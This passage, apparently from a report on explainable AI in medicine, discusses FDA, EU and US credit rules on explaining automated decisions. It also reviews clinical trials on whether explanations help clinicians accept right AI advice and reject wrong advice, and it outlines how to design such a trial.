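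The example patient's balance sheet would provide part of this, because a physician who disagrees with a line can see how much that line matters. But the physician would also need to know where the test's 90% and 10% rates came from, whether those patients resembled the ones at this clinic, and how often the program's predictions had been right. A Shapley ranking for a learned model provides less, because it shows how much a finding changed the output but gives no evidence that the finding should have changed it.

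The inputs themselves have to make sense to the professional. In one of the FDA's examples, software predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but would regulate it if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. A faithful ranking of the inputs by influence could put the variants at the top, but the physician still couldn't judge whether they belonged there.

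Software that supports urgent decisions counts as a device, however well it explains its conclusions. The FDA reasons that professionals making such decisions lack the time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The heart-risk software would be a device if it predicted problems within the next 24 hours. Prescience, which warns of low oxygen up to five minutes ahead, would be a device for the same reason. It would also fail the first criterion because it analyzes continuous readings from monitors.

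Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but kept its overall approach, and still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. A developer whose software predicts problems over the next few days should therefore ask the FDA before assuming that a good explanation will exempt the software from device regulation. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers does not qualify for this exemption, however well it explains them.

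### Whether a ranking is enough

The four rules give explanations to different people for different purposes, so a ranking that satisfies one may not satisfy another:

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What they must be able to learn | Is an influence ranking enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | A refused applicant | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal | Often, if it is faithful, names specific factors and covers whatever caused the refusal |
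| GDPR | A person subject to a fully automated decision, on request | How the system actually used their data to reach the result | Perhaps; adding what change in the data would have altered the result makes it safer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, if a person also influenced the decision |
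| FDA's fourth criterion | A health professional | The basis for the recommendation, well enough to judge it independently | No; it also needs the method, the data and the validation results, and urgent uses fail regardless |

Both EU rights apply only on request, and the request may arrive months after the decision, when the lender has already retrained its model. Running the explanation software on the new model could then produce reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The system should therefore save the inputs, the output, the model version and the baseline with every decision, along with any reasons the decision-maker recorded at the time.

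## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can meet legal requirements and accurately describe the system's behavior without improving people's decisions. To find out whether it helps, a developer has to compare the decisions people make with and without it, including when the system's advice is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake, while reliance is behavior, or how far the advice changes what a person does. A physician may distrust a program but follow it because the clinic is busy, or generally trust it but overrule it in a particular case.

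Questionnaires about trust do not measure how appropriately people rely on advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users make only two kinds of mistake: they reject right advice or follow wrong advice. Adding explanations makes them more willing to accept advice of both kinds:

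| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |

Accuracy rises by two points, but users now follow 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10. They make 80 correct decisions, the same number the system would have made with nobody checking it. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count the explanations as a success.

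Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the system is right. If following a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 32 units to 36. With the same acceptance rates, the explanations would make decisions less accurate for any system that is right less than 75% of the time.

A trial has to report separately how often participants accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Reporting the overall share of appropriate reliance would not help, because in this example it equals accuracy.

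### When the computer is always right

Suermondt and Cooper ran an early trial of whether explanations improve decisions. They tested INSITE, which explains a belief network's conclusions by removing findings. Six anesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each read ten short descriptions of patients undergoing surgery and wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next. They then saw the conclusions of ALARM, an anesthesia belief network, and answered the same questions again. In half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE for explanations. This produced 130 assessments, 65 with explanations and 65 without.

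Participants without explanations added at least one new wrong diagnosis in 7 of their 65 assessments, compared with 1 of 65 with explanations.

The explanations may also have made participants more confident, but two measures of confidence gave different results. An anesthesiologist who compared each participant's planned actions before and after the advice judged that confidence had risen in 31 assessments with explanations and 19 without. A simpler measure, which placed the planned action on a four-step scale from "keep monitoring" to "treat the problem", showed no significant difference (24 assessments against 20).

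Participants did not rate the advice as more helpful when it came with explanations. They rated it better than "somewhat helpful" in 31 assessments with explanations and 35 without. A developer who only asked participants whether the explanations helped would have missed the difference in their diagnoses.

The trial's main weakness is that ALARM was right in every case. Suermondt and Cooper chose such cases to avoid misleading anyone, so any movement toward ALARM's conclusion counted as an improvement. An explanation that merely sounded convincing could have produced the same result. Their first open question was whether INSITE would help users reject a misleading conclusion or give them false confidence in it. A 2024 experiment, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, also used only correct advice.

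The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The tests treated the 130 assessments as if they came from 130 people, although each participant contributed ten, and one person's habits could affect all ten. Suermondt and Cooper also described a result with p = 0.10 as significant, although the usual limit is 0.05. In that result, participants judged ALARM's model too simple for the case in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without. Making users more critical would be a good reason to provide explanations, but the trial does not establish that they have this effect.

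### Deliberately biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan directly tested the effect of wrong advice in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read about patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

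According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw two cases without AI, six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

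The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. The explanation was a heat map on the X-ray. For a biased model, it highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density common at that age, so anyone who could interpret the heat map could see the fault.

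Without AI, the participants made the correct diagnosis 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the lost points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have made no difference. The biased predictions mainly led participants to diagnose a disease the patient did not have.

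Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers thought the faults in the heat maps were obvious and expected participants to notice them. A likely reason they did not is that a heat map shows only a location. The clinician had to infer from a bright patch over bone that the model was using the patient's age. A ranking with "age over 80" at the top would have put the fault in words, but a clinician might have accepted age as a reason, since pneumonia is more common in old people. The experiment did not test such a ranking.

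The two cases without AI showed that both groups given biased predictions did much worse with them than on their own. Comparing the groups only with each other would have shown just a small difference. The cases without AI always came first, however, so practice or tiredness could have affected the size of the drop. The participants also worked through an online survey and could not examine a patient or order another test.

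### Clinicians and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation when the advice was right and when it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed the prediction and the AI's confidence, and the others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. The advice changed their accuracy by these percentage points:

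| Display | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons raised overall accuracy the most, but they also lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, as in the invented example of the 100 cases. The overall gain depended on the AI being right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same, people who read the written reasons would do worse than people with no AI once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%. The differences in overall accuracy between the displays could be due to chance, but when the AI was wrong, the written reasons lowered accuracy more than the prediction alone did, and that difference was statistically significant (p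 = 0.035).

The written reasons could not have helped anyone spot an error, because a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote them to justify a prediction that an image classifier had already made. They did not report what had driven the classifier. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, for example, the text cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, correct advice with written reasons helped people more than correct advice with a heat map or similar images, so the quality of the reasons is unlikely to have been what persuaded people.

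In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of a wide range of skin diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the displays, and Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians.

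That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall much further. If a physician would have named the wrong disease but instead copies a different wrong disease from the AI, they have followed wrong advice without lowering their accuracy. To measure over-reliance on a task this hard, researchers need to count how often physicians adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues looked for "deferential" participants, defined as those who were right only when the AI was right. But a physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and replaced it with another wrong one would also fit this definition. The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more deferential participants among them than among the physicians. Expertise may well protect people from bad advice, but this measure does not distinguish deference from a lack of knowledge.

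Physicians gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7), although this difference could be due to chance. With written reasons, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). Physicians who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to refer a patient to a specialist.

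### Differences between clinicians

Some clinicians can get worse even when the average doesn't show it. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation showed parts of earlier images, from fetuses of known age, that the model had found similar.

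The answers were numbers, so the researchers measured partial reliance with the weight of advice, a score much like the acceptance score in the experiment on SHAP and clinical interpretations:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24, and the sonographer settles on 23. The weight is 3/4.

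This weight does not show whether moving was a good idea, so Nicolson and colleagues also compared the model's error with that of the person's first estimate. If the fetus is 25 weeks old, the model was closer than the sonographer, and moving toward it counts as appropriate reliance. If the fetus is 21 weeks old, the sonographer was closer, and the same move counts as over-reliance. The definition does not consider the accuracy of the final estimate, so in the second case a sonographer who moved from 20 weeks to exactly 21 would be right but would still count as over-relying.

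The average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 with its estimate, and 14.3 with both the estimate and the explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant either. Participants' confidence rose slightly at each stage, but they did not report more trust in the model after seeing its explanations.

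Individual results varied much more. With explanations, error fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98% after they saw explanations, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. That person's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

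In the last stage, under-reliance on the model was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by following it more closely. An explanation that made these clinicians more skeptical of the model would have made their estimates worse.

Nicolson and colleagues could not use a participant's age, experience or earlier opinion of AI to predict who would benefit from explanations. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more. However, the researchers cite a study of prescribing decisions by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no link between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much it influenced them. Developers should not rely on users' own reports to identify those whom the explanations harm.

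With ten participants, some of this variation is probably due to chance. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvements. To separate these effects from the effect of the explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the second stage without explanations.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a larger experiment, with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared) rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. The effect again varied from person to person, with 34 dermatologists doing better with explanations, 22 doing the same and 20 doing worse.

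### Adding more detail

Developers sometimes respond to doubtful users by explaining more. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this on 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked through ten scans without AI, then ten at each of four levels of detail:

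1. The AI's diagnosis alone.
2. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes.
3. The same, with the tumor's estimated location marked on the scan.
4. The same, with separate areas for high and low confidence in the location.

The clinicians were more accurate with every display than they had been without AI. They were most accurate, at about 74%, with the two simplest displays. Marking the tumor's location lowered accuracy by 7.3 points compared with showing the diagnosis alone, and the most detailed display lowered it by 6.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant. The most detailed display also took longer to use, and the clinicians found it harder to understand. Trust did not differ significantly between displays.

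The slower decisions suggest that the detail may have overloaded the clinicians. But everyone saw the displays in order from least to most detailed, so they were also more tired by the later ones. A harder set of scans could have had the same effect. The AI was right about 81% of the time, but Rezaeian and colleagues did not report separately how often clinicians accepted its right and wrong diagnoses. Accuracy could therefore have dropped because clinicians rejected more good advice, accepted more bad advice, or both.

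The clinicians' trust in a suggestion was closely tied to whether they agreed with it (a correlation of 0.85). Similarly, most of the intensive-care staff told Rahman and colleagues that they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking. If people trust advice mainly because they already agree with it, a high trust score is poor evidence that they learned anything from an explanation.

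### What reviews have found

Two 2026 reviews suggest that these mixed results are typical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction, a significant improvement. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

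Another of the eight compared three types of explanation among 118 people. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion, did better than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and trust and satisfaction are attitudes, which don't show whether people made better decisions.

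*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, signals of the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance were among the factors that influenced this. One of the 11 studies varied whether the AI's recommendations were right, and found that explanations improved a combined measure of accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

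This evidence gives developers reason to expect that accurate predictions will help, but little reason to expect that explanations will add much. Most of the results concern heat maps and other explanations of images, so they are weaker evidence about a short ranking of symptoms and test results, which a physician can compare with the patient's record line by line.

### Judging before seeing the advice

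One way to limit over-reliance is to have users record their own judgment before the system shows its advice. They can then compare the advice with that judgment instead of simply adopting the first answer they see.

Xu and colleagues had half of their participants make a diagnosis, see the AI's advice and then decide again. The others saw the advice from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, the two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate.

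The order may still have affected how people reached their answers. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but the difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that read written reasons. Xu and colleagues call their findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to an answer first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports more cautiously that such designs may reduce over-reliance. That caution is justified because final accuracy was equal and there were problems with measuring deference among physicians who rarely knew the answer.

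Advice can still influence people who have already committed to an answer. In INSITE's trial, participants wrote down their diagnoses before they saw ALARM's conclusions, but without explanations they still sometimes added wrong diagnoses afterwards.

The extra step also takes time on every case, including the many where the user and the system agree. Like Miller's evaluative AI, it suits serious decisions that leave time to think, but not urgent alarms.

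### Designing a trial

Suppose a team wants to know whether to show physicians a ranking of findings beside a system's diagnosis, and the system is right 80% of the time. The team can randomly assign physicians to four groups, all of which judge the same 30 cases:

| Group | What it sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | The case alone | Whether the system helps at all, and how often physicians would have been wrong anyway |
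| Advice only | The case and the diagnosis | What the diagnosis does by itself |
| Advice and ranking | The same, with the real ranking | What the ranking adds |
| Advice and shuffled ranking | The same, with the influences reassigned among the findings at random | Whether the content of the ranking matters |

The shuffled ranking is optional but useful. If it raises acceptance as much as the real one, physicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. The researchers shuffled the contributions of the inputs behind a recommended insulin dose, had experts check that no explanation had become plausible by chance, and did not tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. A team that withholds this information should tell participants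 afterwards.

Six of the 30 cases should have wrong advice, to match the system's real error rate. Including more would give the team more chances to observe over-reliance, but changing the mix can reverse the result. In the invented example, explanations raised accuracy slightly. If the advice had been right in only half of the cases, explanations would have lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5% at the same acceptance rates. The team could correct for the mix afterwards, but not for the suspicion physicians would develop toward a system that was wrong half the time.

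The wrong advice should come from the system's own mistakes on past cases. It should include both mistakes that the ranking exposes, such as a diagnosis based mainly on an irrelevant input, and mistakes with a plausible ranking. The team should report results for the two kinds separately, because the ranking will probably help only with the first kind and may make the second more convincing.

The cases should also be neither too hard nor too easy. If physicians without advice are nearly always wrong, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice cannot lower their accuracy much, and if they are nearly always right, good advice cannot raise it much. A pilot test can check the difficulty and whether other doctors agree about which advice is wrong. Each physician should see the cases in a different random order, so that practice and tiredness affect all the cases equally.

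The main results should be how often physicians accept right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, measured by whether they chose the system's diagnosis. Accuracy, time per case and confidence are secondary results. Answers to questions about trust and satisfaction can help explain the results, but the team should not use them to decide whether the ranking goes into the product. Before the trial, the team should write down how much extra over-reliance it would accept for a given gain in accuracy, because it will be harder to be strict once the results are in.

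This takes more people than most of the experiments described here had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often physicians follow wrong advice, the team needs about 385 independent judgments of such advice in each group. Judgments by the same physician are not independent, so if each physician makes six, with a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 770 judgments from about 130 physicians. The analysis must also allow for differences between physicians and between cases, which INSITE's trial did not do. A smaller team could drop the shuffled ranking or settle for detecting only a larger effect.

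Researchers cannot give deliberately wrong advice about real patients, but a simulation can be more realistic than an online form. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit and reviewed the data for six patients with sepsis. A researcher playing the nurse then asked them what to prescribe for the next hour. In an earlier pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the team's ratings of the AI recommendations as safe or unsafe.

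If the ranking does well in simulation, the team can test it in real care by comparing advice that includes the ranking with advice that doesn't, relying on the mistakes the system makes naturally. That trial should run for months, because every experiment described here recorded people's first reactions to an unfamiliar display. Physicians who see a ranking every day may learn to spot the system's faults, or they may stop reading the ranking.
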